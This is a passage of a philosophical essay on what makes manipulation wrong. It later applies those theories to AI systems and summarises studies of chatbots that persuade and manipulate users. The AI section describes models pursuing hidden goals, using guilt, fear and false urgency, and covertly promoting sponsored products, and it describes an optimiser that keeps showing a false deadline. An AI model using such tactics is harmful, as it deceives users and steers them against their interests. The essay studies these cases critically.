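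Such limits can't come from the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues note that the mathematics of an example can also fit a different story, in which the influence seems welcome. The table could describe a boy whose teacher makes him practise the piano. He starts by hating the practice (−6) but comes to love the music (+9), and he is grateful that she pushed him. Most people would think better of the teacher than of the assistant, even though the scores are the same. If they are right, the reason must lie in facts missing from the table, such as whether the boy knew what his teacher was trying to do and whether she had the right to do it.

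## What makes wrongful influence wrong, and when it is justified

The piano teacher and the insurance assistant both change what someone wants, and both have the same scores in the table. If only the assistant wrongs anyone, something about how it treats Nadia must explain why. Most explanations philosophers have proposed concern manipulation, and we can test each one by looking for cases of wrongful manipulation that it doesn't cover.

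### Influence that benefits the person

Harm seems to explain only part of why manipulation is wrong. The false notice in case E may cost Nadia money, and manipulation can also keep people in abusive relationships or draw them into exploitative contracts. But if harm were the whole explanation, nobody could wrong a person by manipulating her for her own good. The nurse who flirts with a heart patient to get him to take his medicine makes him healthier, and people who object to well-meant nudges usually still object after learning that the nudges work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any people hold that manipulation is wrong only because it harms, though harm plausibly makes it worse.

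Someone who cares only about welfare can still object to manipulation in general. Sunstein argues in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) that people tend to know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so an outsider who replaces their choices with his own is likely to choose badly. This is a strong objection to manipulation by Mike, who knows less than his daughter Janice about what a trip to Brazil would mean to her. It is a weaker objection to manipulation by an adviser who has studied every insurance plan on the market, and weaker still if he also knows the customer well and wants the best for her.

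Sunstein also argues on Kantian grounds that manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. This reason could apply to the nurse, but we would still need to explain how a patient who decides for himself to take his medicine has lost any autonomy.

### Whether manipulation takes away autonomy

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she pointed out that manipulators leave the choice to their victims and usually depend on them to make it. Iago, for example, needs Othello to decide to kill Desdemona. Buss concluded that manipulation doesn't undermine autonomy, because it doesn't take away choice.

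She is right about Othello, but her conclusion follows only if making their own choices is enough for people to keep their autonomy. Autonomy also depends on the reasons and motives behind a choice, and Iago supplied Othello's. A false belief can stop people from achieving their chosen ends, even if it leaves their values and ability to reason intact. In this sense, the false notice makes Nadia less autonomous, even though she makes the purchase herself.

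However, a printer's error in a brochure could mislead her just as badly without anyone wronging her. Lost autonomy can therefore only partly explain the wrong, and the rest of the explanation must lie in how someone caused the loss.

Buss also argues that autonomous people wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People who are courting may hide how keen they are or stage a meeting that looks like chance, and few would want a courtship with none of this. But a woman who enjoys such tactics from a suitor hasn't accepted them from her insurer. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can reasonably reply that the manipulation people would welcome isn't wrongful, but then the wrong depends on what people would agree to as well as on how much autonomy they lose.

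Manipulation can also increase autonomy. Suppose a woman has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. A friend guilt-trips her into staying away by exaggerating how much her sister gave up to help her leave. The friend seems to be supporting the woman's own decision. But honest support would have been better, which suggests that the guilt trip is still wrong in one respect.

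A defender of the autonomy explanation could say that the friend reduced the woman's autonomy for an evening but protected it for years. The short-term loss would explain why an honest method was preferable, and the long-term gain why the friend acted rightly overall. This answer treats autonomy as a good that we can add up over a lifetime. People who regard autonomy as a claim on others will reply that more control next year doesn't make up for interfering with the woman's decision tonight.

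### Using a person's own reasoning against her

Kantians think manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator treats the other person. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it gets the other person to act. But a passenger also uses a taxi driver to get home, and Kant objected only to using someone *merely* as a means. Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* notes that many people think it impossible to say precisely when this happens, but proposes an answer. The Kantian account also risks making respect too intellectual. If respecting people meant offering them nothing but arguments, it would be disrespectful to show drivers a frightening film about texting at the wheel.

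Massimo Renzo avoids much of this difficulty by identifying a particular way of using someone. On his account, manipulators rely on a person's ability to think and act. Drugging Othello would disable that ability, whereas Iago uses it. Renzo holds that this turns a person's agency against itself to serve the manipulator's ends. This may be why people often feel ashamed as well as angry when they discover that someone has manipulated them.

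The friend's guilt trip is a problem for this explanation because it is meant to help the woman achieve her own goal. Renzo answers that a paternalist still imposes his own end, that the other person should get what she wants, and doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. But a friend who phoned every evening with honest encouragement would have the same end and would impose nothing. The guilt trip differs in its method, which distorts the woman's idea of what she owes her sister just when she is relying on that idea to decide. Renzo's definition of manipulation covers this well, but his point about whose ends the manipulator serves adds little in paternalistic cases.

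Robert Noggle, who has doubts about Kantian accounts, offers a simpler explanation. If manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, it is bad because mistakes are bad. The nurse's patient therefore has a complaint even though he gets better, because he let a flirtation decide a medical question. In *Manipulation and the Value of Rational Agency*, Werner accepts that Kant's original framework makes it hard to understand how rational agency could be vulnerable. But he thinks a revised Kantian view could succeed and would overcome the limitations of Noggle's explanation.

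The main difficulty for Noggle is that a person can make the same mistake without being wronged. Suppose Nadia misreads a genuine notice and thinks that an offer ends tonight. She makes the same mistake as in case E, with the same consequences, but nobody has wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly doubts that the badness of a mistake explains why people often experience manipulation as a violation. A defender of Noggle could reply that mistakes are like pain, which is bad whether it comes from a headache or a punch, though only the person who throws the punch wrongs anyone. This is a good reply, but it relies on a duty not to cause mistakes in other people. That duty must have exceptions, since chess players may set traps for their opponents, and the badness of mistakes doesn't explain what the exceptions are.

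### Whether the wrong is only the breach of another right

All these explanations are attempts to find something wrong with manipulation itself. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) observes that most philosophers think they can define what makes it wrong in non-moral terms, without mentioning any other wrong. She rejects this and defends what she calls the reductive view, that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right.

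Her view works well for Nadia's assistant. The false notice infringes Nadia's right not to be lied to about the terms of a sale. When the assistant detects her anxiety in case F, it may infringe a right to privacy. If it claims to compare the whole market, she has a right to that comparison, and omitting the plan in case C infringes that right. Once Nadia has made these complaints, it isn't obvious that saying the assistant manipulated her adds another.

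Manipulation within families is harder for the reductive view to explain. Noggle begins his 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* by remarking that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends and relatives. Mike might sincerely believe everything he tells Janice about Brazil, and he takes nothing that belongs to her. If he infringes a right, it isn't a familiar one. Gibert could propose a right not to have one's parents exploit one's guilt, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she needs rights that we have independent reason to believe in. Otherwise she could invent a new right for every awkward case. She also couldn't appeal to a general right not to be manipulated, because that would bring back the idea that manipulation is wrong in itself.

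Patricia Greenspan's work suggests that such rights come from the terms of a relationship. She thinks immoral manipulation violates these terms, which are different for parents and children, for friends, and for buyers and sellers. She also suggests that autonomy is less central in small personal relationships, though it still places important limits on them. Janice could then say that a father who respects his adult daughter doesn't spend a weekend wearing her down. This seems to describe her complaint better than an appeal to autonomy in general.

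But strangers have few such terms to violate. Suppose a woman on a train learns that the passenger opposite is leaving for a new job abroad. To see whether she can change his mind, she keeps steering the conversation to his elderly mother, until he feels so guilty that he gets off at the next station. He had good reasons to go, and his mother wanted him to. Most people would think the woman wronged him, although she told him nothing false and broke no promise.

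Renzo, who has criticised the reductive view, can explain this case directly. The woman used the man's conscience to make him act against his reasons, which Renzo considers wrong in itself. Gibert would have to find another right that the woman infringed, perhaps one that protects people's minds.

### A right against mental interference

In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, similar to the right over their bodies that nearly everyone recognises. One of his arguments is that some ways of influencing a person's mind seem to wrong her, and he thinks such a right best explains why. Subliminal images show why a right over one's body may not explain all these wrongs. If a casino drugged its customers' drinks to keep them playing, it would violate their rights over their bodies. If it instead kept them playing by flashing images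 too briefly for them to notice, it would still seem to wrong them, even though the images would affect their bodies no more than any other light does.

Douglas's other argument is that people own themselves, and therefore their minds, and so have a right against interference with their minds. Even if people do own themselves, that doesn't settle what counts as interference. A homeowner can keep strangers out of her kitchen but can't stop them from painting their own houses in colours she dislikes. Similarly, people change each other's minds whenever they speak, and nobody has a right against all such influence.

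Douglas limits the right to protection against some actions that alter people's mental states through processes "insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration". For example, a pill that made someone believe it was raining would work just as well in sunshine, whereas someone who formed that belief by looking at the sky would have believed the opposite if it had been clear. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) adds that the alteration must be significant, which would exclude trivial effects such as those of a shop's cheerful music.

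The clearest infringements are interventions that change someone's mental states by physically altering her brain without her consent. Douglas thinks that some psychological methods can infringe the right too, including subliminal images and conditioning. His example of conditioning is the loot box, a computer-game purchase whose contents the player learns only after buying it. Unpredictable rewards can make buying a habit, whether or not the next box is worth its price.

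On this account, case G may infringe the right if the assistant made Nadia want full cover by conditioning her, but not if it taught her what hospital treatment costs. Case F depends on whether the hospital stories would have frightened her just as much if the danger had been much smaller. The false notice in case E probably doesn't infringe the right, because Nadia responds sensibly to what looks like evidence. The ten steps in case D don't either, because they obstruct what she does rather than altering her mind. So the right can't explain every wrongful influence. But it may explain why what the woman on the train did was wrong, if the guilt she produced depended on her skill rather than on what the man owed his mother.

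In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) had already considered the legal version of the idea, a right against "significant, nonconsensual interference" with one's mind, modelled on the right to bodily integrity that many states recognise.

### Explanations that don't presuppose freedom

Someone who defines unfreedom as wrongful interference can't say that interference is wrong because it reduces freedom, since that would be circular. She needs an explanation of the wrong that she can apply before she knows who is free. Most of the explanations above meet this requirement, but only in some versions.

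| Explanation of the wrong | When she can use it | When it becomes circular |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Harm means a loss of welfare. | Losing freedom is itself one of the harms. |
| **Loss of autonomy** | Autonomy depends on competence and on what a person would endorse. | Autonomy requires freedom from manipulation, and "manipulation" means influence that wrongfully reduces freedom. |
| **Using her agency against her** | She can recognise interference with someone's reasoning without knowing that person's rights. | She recognises misuse of someone's agency only by asking whether it violates that person's freedom. |
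| **Causing mistakes** | A mistake is a false belief, an excessive fear or a failure of will. | A mistake includes failing to see that one is unfree. |
| **Infringing another right** | The right is a right to privacy, for example, or to what someone promised. | The right is a right to freedom. |
| **Mental interference** | The right rests on judgements about cases or on self-ownership. | Self-ownership rests on the value of freedom. |

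Klenk's view that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour would not be enough for her alone, because she would still have to say what the injustice was. Renzo's and Douglas's accounts look most useful to her. Both describe an interference with thinking that she can identify without a theory of freedom, and explain why the person affected has a complaint.

Love, by contrast, starts from a right to independence, so she can say without circularity that a manipulator wrongs someone by directing that person's will, and that this wrong is itself a violation of freedom. But she still has to say when influencing someone's will amounts to directing it, and Renzo's account could help her do that.

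### The interrogator and the bomber

Influence that wrongs someone in one respect may still be justified. An interrogator has caught a man who has hidden a bomb in a city and refuses to say where. She falsely tells him that his accomplice has confessed, and he gives away the location in time for the police to defuse the bomb. She has manipulated him, but nearly everyone would say she did the right thing.

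If manipulation is wrong by definition, then either she acted wrongly or she didn't manipulate him, and both are hard to believe. Allen Wood, who prefers neutral definitions, compares definitions that include wrongness to defining murder as wrongful homicide. If we have to condemn a killing before we can call it murder, we can't then condemn it because it was murder. This objection doesn't rule out definitions that mention deception or interference with reasoning, which explain why "manipulation" usually expresses disapproval without containing the word "wrong".

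Someone could instead define manipulation neutrally and still hold that it is never justified, as Kant said of lying. The bomber example makes that view very hard to accept, which leaves three less extreme views.

On the first view, manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, so the interrogator had a moral reason not to trick the bomber, but the lives at stake outweighed it. The bomber's evil purpose may also have weakened his complaint. This view implies that she should have used honest means if they would have got him to talk. On the second view, manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning that it is wrong unless something in the situation cancels the presumption. If the danger or the bomber's purpose cancels it, the interrogator had no moral reason even to prefer an honest method.

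Marcia Baron holds that in some activities nothing counts against manipulation. For example, dramatists play on the audience's emotions, and footballers trick goalkeepers into moving the wrong way. In other activities, she holds, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, but stronger reasons can justify it.

We can see why the combination is useful by changing whom the interrogator tricks. The bomber had no claim to keep his secret, and it is doubtful that the interrogator owes him even an apology. Suppose instead that she uses a similar lie to get the location from an innocent witness who is too frightened of the bomber to speak. This lie is just as justified, but it would be natural for the interrogator to explain herself afterwards and apologise. The presumption may not apply to the bomber at all, whereas the witness was wronged, even though the lives saved outweighed that wrong.

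In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He adds that it isn't pro tanto bad either, because people rely on it to cooperate, overcome psychological barriers and understand one another where rational persuasion would fail.

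Cohen's first argument works against anyone who thinks that a single feature makes all manipulation wrong. It doesn't refute the presumption that manipulation is wrong, since different features could make most cases wrong. Cohen replies that most cases aren't bad, but this depends on how broadly he uses the word "manipulation". If distracting a nervous guest with a joke is manipulation, then much manipulation is kind. People who use the word more narrowly, for the tactics Iago and Mike use, can agree with him about the joke and still hold the presumption.

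### Steering people for their own good or at their request

A friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from her abuser has a better justification than most paternalists, because the danger is serious and the woman has already decided to leave. Neither is true in the case of Mike and Janice's holiday. If honest encouragement has failed, the friend's guilt trip may well be the right choice. Baron thinks manipulativeness is a vice of trying too hard to influence others, and the opposite vice is trying too little, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home.

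The friend might also justify her guilt trip as a way to undo the abuser's manipulation, since abusers often manipulate their partners. This argument is risky. Sarah Skwire criticised two economists for too readily seeing manipulation wherever poorer people made choices the economists thought irrational. Someone who assumes that only a manipulated woman would go back may stop listening to her reasons, for example that she can't afford to live alone. If money is the problem, the friend could help her find somewhere to live, and the guilt trip would no longer be justified.

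Whether an honest alternative exists also depends on how much power people have. Greenspan notes that people sometimes defend manipulation by women on the ground that subordination leaves them few other ways to get what they want. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, similarly thinks that manipulation by prisoners may be a normal response to being locked up. A prisoner who flatters a guard to be allowed to phone his daughter has a better excuse than a guard who flatters a prisoner, though the flattered guard may still have a complaint.

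Consent can remove the wrong altogether. Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling asks his sister to keep him away from the racecourse on Saturdays by any harmless trick. On Saturday she falsely tells him that her car has broken down, and he spends the afternoon trying to mend it. She uses his kindness to lead him into a mistake, but she doesn't seem to wrong him at all, because he has given up any claim to the truth about such things and she is carrying out his own plan. On Douglas and Forsberg's description, his consent also means that she doesn't infringe his right to mental integrity.

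The woman in the abuser case decided to leave her partner, but she never gave her friend permission to trick her into keeping to that decision. The friend therefore needs a justification that the sister doesn't.

The man's permission covers a story about a car but not a false report that their mother has died. He can also withdraw it. If he calmly tells his sister that he no longer wants her help, she should stop. But if he tells her this with a betting slip in his hand, he may only be doing what he warned her he would do. Ulysses' sailors faced this problem when he begged them to untie him. The siblings would be sensible to agree in advance on how he can cancel, perhaps by giving a day's notice.

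Nadia could make a similar arrangement. If she tends to cancel her insurance whenever money is short and regret it within a week, she might ask the assistant to make her go through ten steps to cancel. The steps would protect a decision of hers, as long as she could remove them by giving notice. They would obstruct her just as much as the company's steps in case D, but she would have no grounds for complaint. A sentence buried in the terms of use wouldn't justify the steps, because she wouldn't have asked for them.

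### Two meanings of "immoral"

"Immoral" can mean wrong in one respect (prima facie) or wrong on balance, and an act can be wrong in one respect but right on balance. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* distinguishes these senses, arguing that sexual liberals should regard some seduction as always prima facie immoral and at least sometimes immoral on balance. Anyone who says that only immoral interference makes people unfree has to choose which sense they mean.

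If "immoral" means wrong on balance, the bomber loses no freedom when the interrogator tricks him, because she does the right thing. If it means pro tanto wrong, and tricking him is pro tanto wrong, he loses some freedom, but she is justified in taking it. If the presumption against manipulation doesn't apply to him at all, he loses no freedom in either sense.

Some moralised theories can set the bomber's case aside. He has no right to keep the bomb's location secret, so on Bader's definitions he is "not-free" to do so whatever the interrogator does. The woman leaving her abuser is a better test, because she does have a right to go back. If her friend's guilt trip is justified, the on-balance reading implies that it leaves her entirely free to return. Now suppose a second woman's friend uses the same guilt trip, with the same effect, to keep her from a partner who is tiresome but harmless.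 That guilt trip isn't justified, so on this reading the second woman is less free. The women differ in freedom because one of the men is dangerous, even though both stay away out of the same guilt.

Under the on-balance reading, the friend also can't use the woman's loss of freedom as a reason against the guilt trip when deciding what to do. She would first have to know whether the guilt trip was justified to know whether it would reduce the woman's freedom at all. Under the pro tanto reading, she can recognise the loss and weigh it against the danger. The loss remains even when stronger reasons justify the guilt trip, though it isn't an extra reason on top of the wrong, since the definition makes it depend on that wrong.

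The pro tanto reading is therefore better, but people who moralise freedom may not like its implications. They wanted to say that legitimate influence leaves people free, and they would now have to admit that justified influence can make someone less free, as when health officials confine a healthy traveller who might be carrying a disease. This brings them closer to the neutral view, on which any interference reduces freedom but may still be justified. They would still disagree with it about a justly convicted prisoner, who is not unfree on either moralised reading if he forfeited his claim to leave by committing the crime.

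## Influence by systems that have no intentions of their own

The interrogator, the friend and the woman on the train all knew what they were doing, and so far the owner of Nadia's assistant has chosen each tactic because it increases sales. But many companies choose only what to measure, such as clicks, sales or minutes spent, and their programs try different tactics until the number goes up. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program can manipulate anyone, and about who is to blame if it does.

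### How a program arrives at a tactic nobody chose

Suppose the assistant can show Nadia one of three messages before she pays: a summary of the plan, a customer's review, or a notice that the offer ends tonight. The program shows each message to 1,000 customers and counts how many buy. It counts 50 after the summary, 60 after the review and 90 after the notice, so it then shows nearly everyone the notice. An employee wrote the notice for a real sale in March. That sale has ended, but the program records only whether customers buy, so it still shows the notice in April. This is case E, although nobody decided to lie.

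Case F can arise in the same way. Suppose the program also records how long customers spend on each page. Those who keep going back to the page about hospital bills buy more after reading patients' stories, so the program shows them more stories. The program has no concept of anxiety, and no employee suggested frightening anxious people.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases its reward during training. A video recommender, for example, might steer people into a long series because viewers who have watched several episodes tend to continue even after losing interest. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also learn manipulative behavior from novels and websites without being rewarded for it. If developers then train a model to win people's approval, it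 may learn to sound authoritative even when it is wrong.

If engineers regularly retrain a system and keep whichever version earns the most, they may gradually select for long-term manipulative strategies, even if each version only predicts the next click and never plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues see some evidence that real systems have learned manipulative behaviour, since social media companies have had to make clickbait and angry posts less prominent. But publishers and users have their own reasons to produce such posts, so the algorithms may explain only part of the problem.

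### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a definition, because each is hard to measure or would lead to odd verdicts.

Engineers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path leads from a program's choices to its reward through the user's beliefs or wants, the program has an incentive to change them. In the insurance example, the path runs from the notice, through Nadia's belief about the deadline, to the sale. But a program with an incentive to mislead people may never discover how, and an untrained program could mislead someone by chance. Engineers can therefore use incentives to identify where to expect manipulation, but not to show that it has happened.

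Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. A program that sends a misleading message once at random is different from one that keeps sending it because it works. But it is hard to say what intent could mean for a program.

An influence is covert to the degree that the user is unaware of how the system is changing her. Researchers can't measure this just by asking users, who may misunderstand the system or say they noticed something because the question suggested it. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, because an open influence is either persuasion or coercion. The nagging teenager is a counterexample to this claim, just as it is to the hidden-influence account. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more cautious and treats covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

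To judge whether an influence harmed someone, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. If a news site's recommendations change someone's politics, we need to know how her views would have developed otherwise. But she might have seen posts in random order, posts in order of date or a competitor's recommendations, or she might not have used a news site at all, and each comparison could give a different answer. A program that chooses maths exercises to help a pupil learn influences her deliberately without manipulating her, so we can't avoid the problem by counting every deliberate influence as manipulation.

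The false notice in April has at least two of the four features. The program has an incentive to show it, and Nadia doesn't know that the deadline is invented. The notice also harms her if she buys a worse plan than she would have with more time. The fourth feature is intent, and it is disputed whether the program had any.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional influence. On their view, the owner manipulates Nadia if he knows what the program is doing and lets it continue. If he has never looked, nobody manipulates her, and the notice is more like a misprint in a brochure than a lie. This fits the idea that manipulation is something people do to each other. But it also perversely lets the owner avoid manipulating his customers by never checking what his program tells them.

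Other philosophers think manipulators don't need to intend to mislead or pressure anyone. For example, Joan may send her relatives extravagant gifts because she wants their attention, without meaning to make them feel guilty. But it isn't obvious that a program wants anything. Anyone who thinks a program can manipulate people must show either that it has something that plays the role of an aim, or that manipulation doesn't require one.

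Some computer scientists have proposed tests for intent that don't mention consciousness. On Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's account, which Carroll and colleagues summarise, an agent intends an action, roughly, if it performs it, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to serve its goals better. The program that picks the notice comes close to passing this test, since it had three messages to choose from and picked the one with the best sales record. Zachary Kenton and colleagues identify agents by asking whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The program would eventually drop the notice if it began to put customers off, whereas a misprint would stay in the brochure.

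These tests help predict what a program will do, but they don't show that it deserves blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that their use of "intent" implies nothing about a system's moral status, and that designers remain responsible for making the system safe.

Jessica Pepp and colleagues, and separately Sven Nyholm, suggest that machines manipulate people only in a looser sense of the word. On one reading, a program can affect people as a manipulator would without intending to, just as a chess program can attack a queen without hostility. This seems a fair description of what happens to Nadia, but it leaves open who, if anyone, has wronged her.

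Klenk's account is easier to extend to machines because its test for manipulation is whether the influencer cares if his method reveals reasons. A program that counts only sales takes no account of Nadia's reasons. If manipulation also requires an aim, the owner has one, because he wants sales and chose a program that pursues them by whatever method works. On this view, he manipulates her even if he has never heard of the notice.

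This is the most convincing answer for cases like Nadia's. A manager who pays his salespeople only by commission and never asks how they sell shares the blame if they lie to customers. The owner of the assistant has created the same sort of incentive, but there is no salesperson to share the blame with him.

But Klenk's account is as broad for programs as for people. On that account, the useful fact in case A would still be manipulation if the program showed it only to raise sales. A more useful question is what precautions the owner owed Nadia. He could easily have given every notice an expiry date or checked a sample of what customers saw. Doing neither was careless enough to wrong her.

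Suppose the owner took every reasonable precaution, and the program still found a trick nobody could have foreseen. Nadia would make the same mistake and lose the same money, but he wouldn't have wronged her unless he learned of the trick and did nothing. Someone who thinks only wrongful interference makes people unfree would have to say that she lost freedom through the careless owner's program but not through the careful owner's. Under a neutral theory that counts any impairment other people cause, she lost freedom in both cases.

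### Influence that adapts to each person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for steering that uses data to adapt continuously to each person. Her example is satellite navigation, which suggests a route and immediately works out another if the driver misses a turn. A default on a pension form, by contrast, is the same for every new employee until someone changes the form.

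On Yeung's account, a hypernudge adapts to what the person does, to changes around her, and to patterns in the behaviour of everyone else who uses the system. It also sends data about her back to the designer, who can store it and use it for other purposes.

This makes it harder for people to protect themselves. Saghai thinks a nudge preserves freedom of choice if the person can easily resist it. Nadia may notice a preselected plan and reject it, but an adaptive program can then try a review, a story or a different time of day, and keep using whatever she fails to resist. Even if she could easily resist each attempt, she might still be very likely to give in eventually.

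Personalisation also makes it harder to find out what a company is doing. A journalist can count and report the ten steps that every customer has to go through to cancel, but customers who each see something different may not realise they share a complaint. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, points out that even the company may be unable to monitor all the versions it generates or recover them later.

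Hypernudges may still be no more effective than ordinary persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of tailoring a chatbot's political arguments to each person, using information such as age, party and initial opinions. On average, tailored arguments moved opinions less than half a point further on a 100-point scale than untailored ones, and no method added more than one point. This is good evidence against the popular fear that a chatbot needs only a person's profile to change her mind, but weaker evidence about Yeung's hypernudges, which can learn from months of behaviour and change the options as well as the arguments.

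### Evidence that AI systems persuade

The tests of tailoring were part of three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The model was told to persuade each participant of a political position, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points.

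The more persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% when told to concentrate on information. The researchers also built a system that generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the openly available models they tested, this raised the effect on opinions by 2.3 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was a side effect, since nobody told the system to prefer inaccurate replies.

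The falsehoods may not be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims seemed to affect persuasion more than their accuracy did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further.

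In another of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

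Most of the effect faded. Participants who returned five to ten months after the political conversations had kept 1.9 of the 12.9 points by which AI had moved them, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked about politics with a stranger for 14 minutes, which few people do in ordinary life.

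Changing someone's mind with facts is normally rational persuasion, so these results don't by themselves show that AI manipulates people. But calling it rational assumes that people can assess what they are told, and the participants weren't good at this. Their judgments about whether a persuader had lied were almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than anyone could look up while chatting.

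Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to the listener. Either would be fairly close to ordinary persuasion. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. An AI that exploited this habit by piling up weak claims would be much closer to a manipulator, even if every claim were true.

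### Evidence that AI systems manipulate

Some studies, such as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), measure manipulation by changes in belief, but good arguments change beliefs too. To show that a system manipulates people, researchers also need evidence that, for example, it hid its aim, pushed people towards something bad for them or used objectionable tactics.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 participants discuss imaginary dilemmas about money or relationships with AI agents, some of which had a hidden aim. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. In the money dilemmas, people moved towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden aim. With a neutral agent, they did so in 28% of cases according to the detailed results, but 36% according to the paper's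 summary. In the relationship dilemmas, the figures were about 42% with a hidden-aim agent and 13% with a neutral one. Giving the agents a list of established manipulation tactics made little difference.

This would be manipulation on most accounts, since the agents concealed their aim and steered people towards options the researchers had designed to be worse. But the choices were hypothetical, and a participant who would check reviews before buying a real product might not bother when no money is at stake.

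*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examined tactics as well as results. The study tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read cards that favoured one side. In some conversations, the model had instructions to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics. In others, it had a hidden goal but was not told to use such tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

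Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. The 8.8% matters more for systems without intentions of their own, because it suggests that a goal alone can lead a model to use manipulative tactics. However, someone still had to give the model the goal and tell it to keep that goal hidden.

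Using more of these tactics often made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to adopt its position. The researchers call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate people who responded to good arguments from people who responded to manipulation. So the experiment is good evidence that the model used manipulative tactics and changed minds, but not that the manipulation caused the change.

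*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Nadia's case. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", but didn't tell most of the readers. The table shows how many people chose a sponsored book.

| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book |
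|---|---|
| **Ordinary search with sponsored books near the top** | 22.4% |
| **Chatbot that lists sponsored books first but describes them neutrally** | 26.8% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade readers to choose them** | 61.2% |
| **The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade readers and hide that it is doing so** | 40.7% |

Someone who ignored the sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting the sponsored books first in the chat raised that rate only slightly, while a chatbot that argued for them roughly tripled it. A commission might therefore affect Nadia much more if the assistant talked her into a plan than if it put that plan at the top of a list. The experiment didn't test a preselected box like the one in case B, though.

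Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, the chatbot promoted them regardless of what each reader would enjoy. On Gorin's account, this makes it a good example of influence that fails to track reasons. The warning and labels removed much of the secrecy but did not significantly reduce the effect. If manipulation must be hidden, most of the labeled influence was no longer manipulation, even though the chatbot still promoted books without regard to readers' tastes.

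It is less clear that the readers lost much. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. Only about five percentage points fewer kept theirs after learning which books were sponsored. But the wrong book does a reader very little harm, while the wrong insurance plan could leave Nadia with hospital bills she can't pay.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

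In all these experiments, researchers told the AI what to aim for. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, instead examined apps that people already use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They had GPT-4o play a user, chat briefly with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies.

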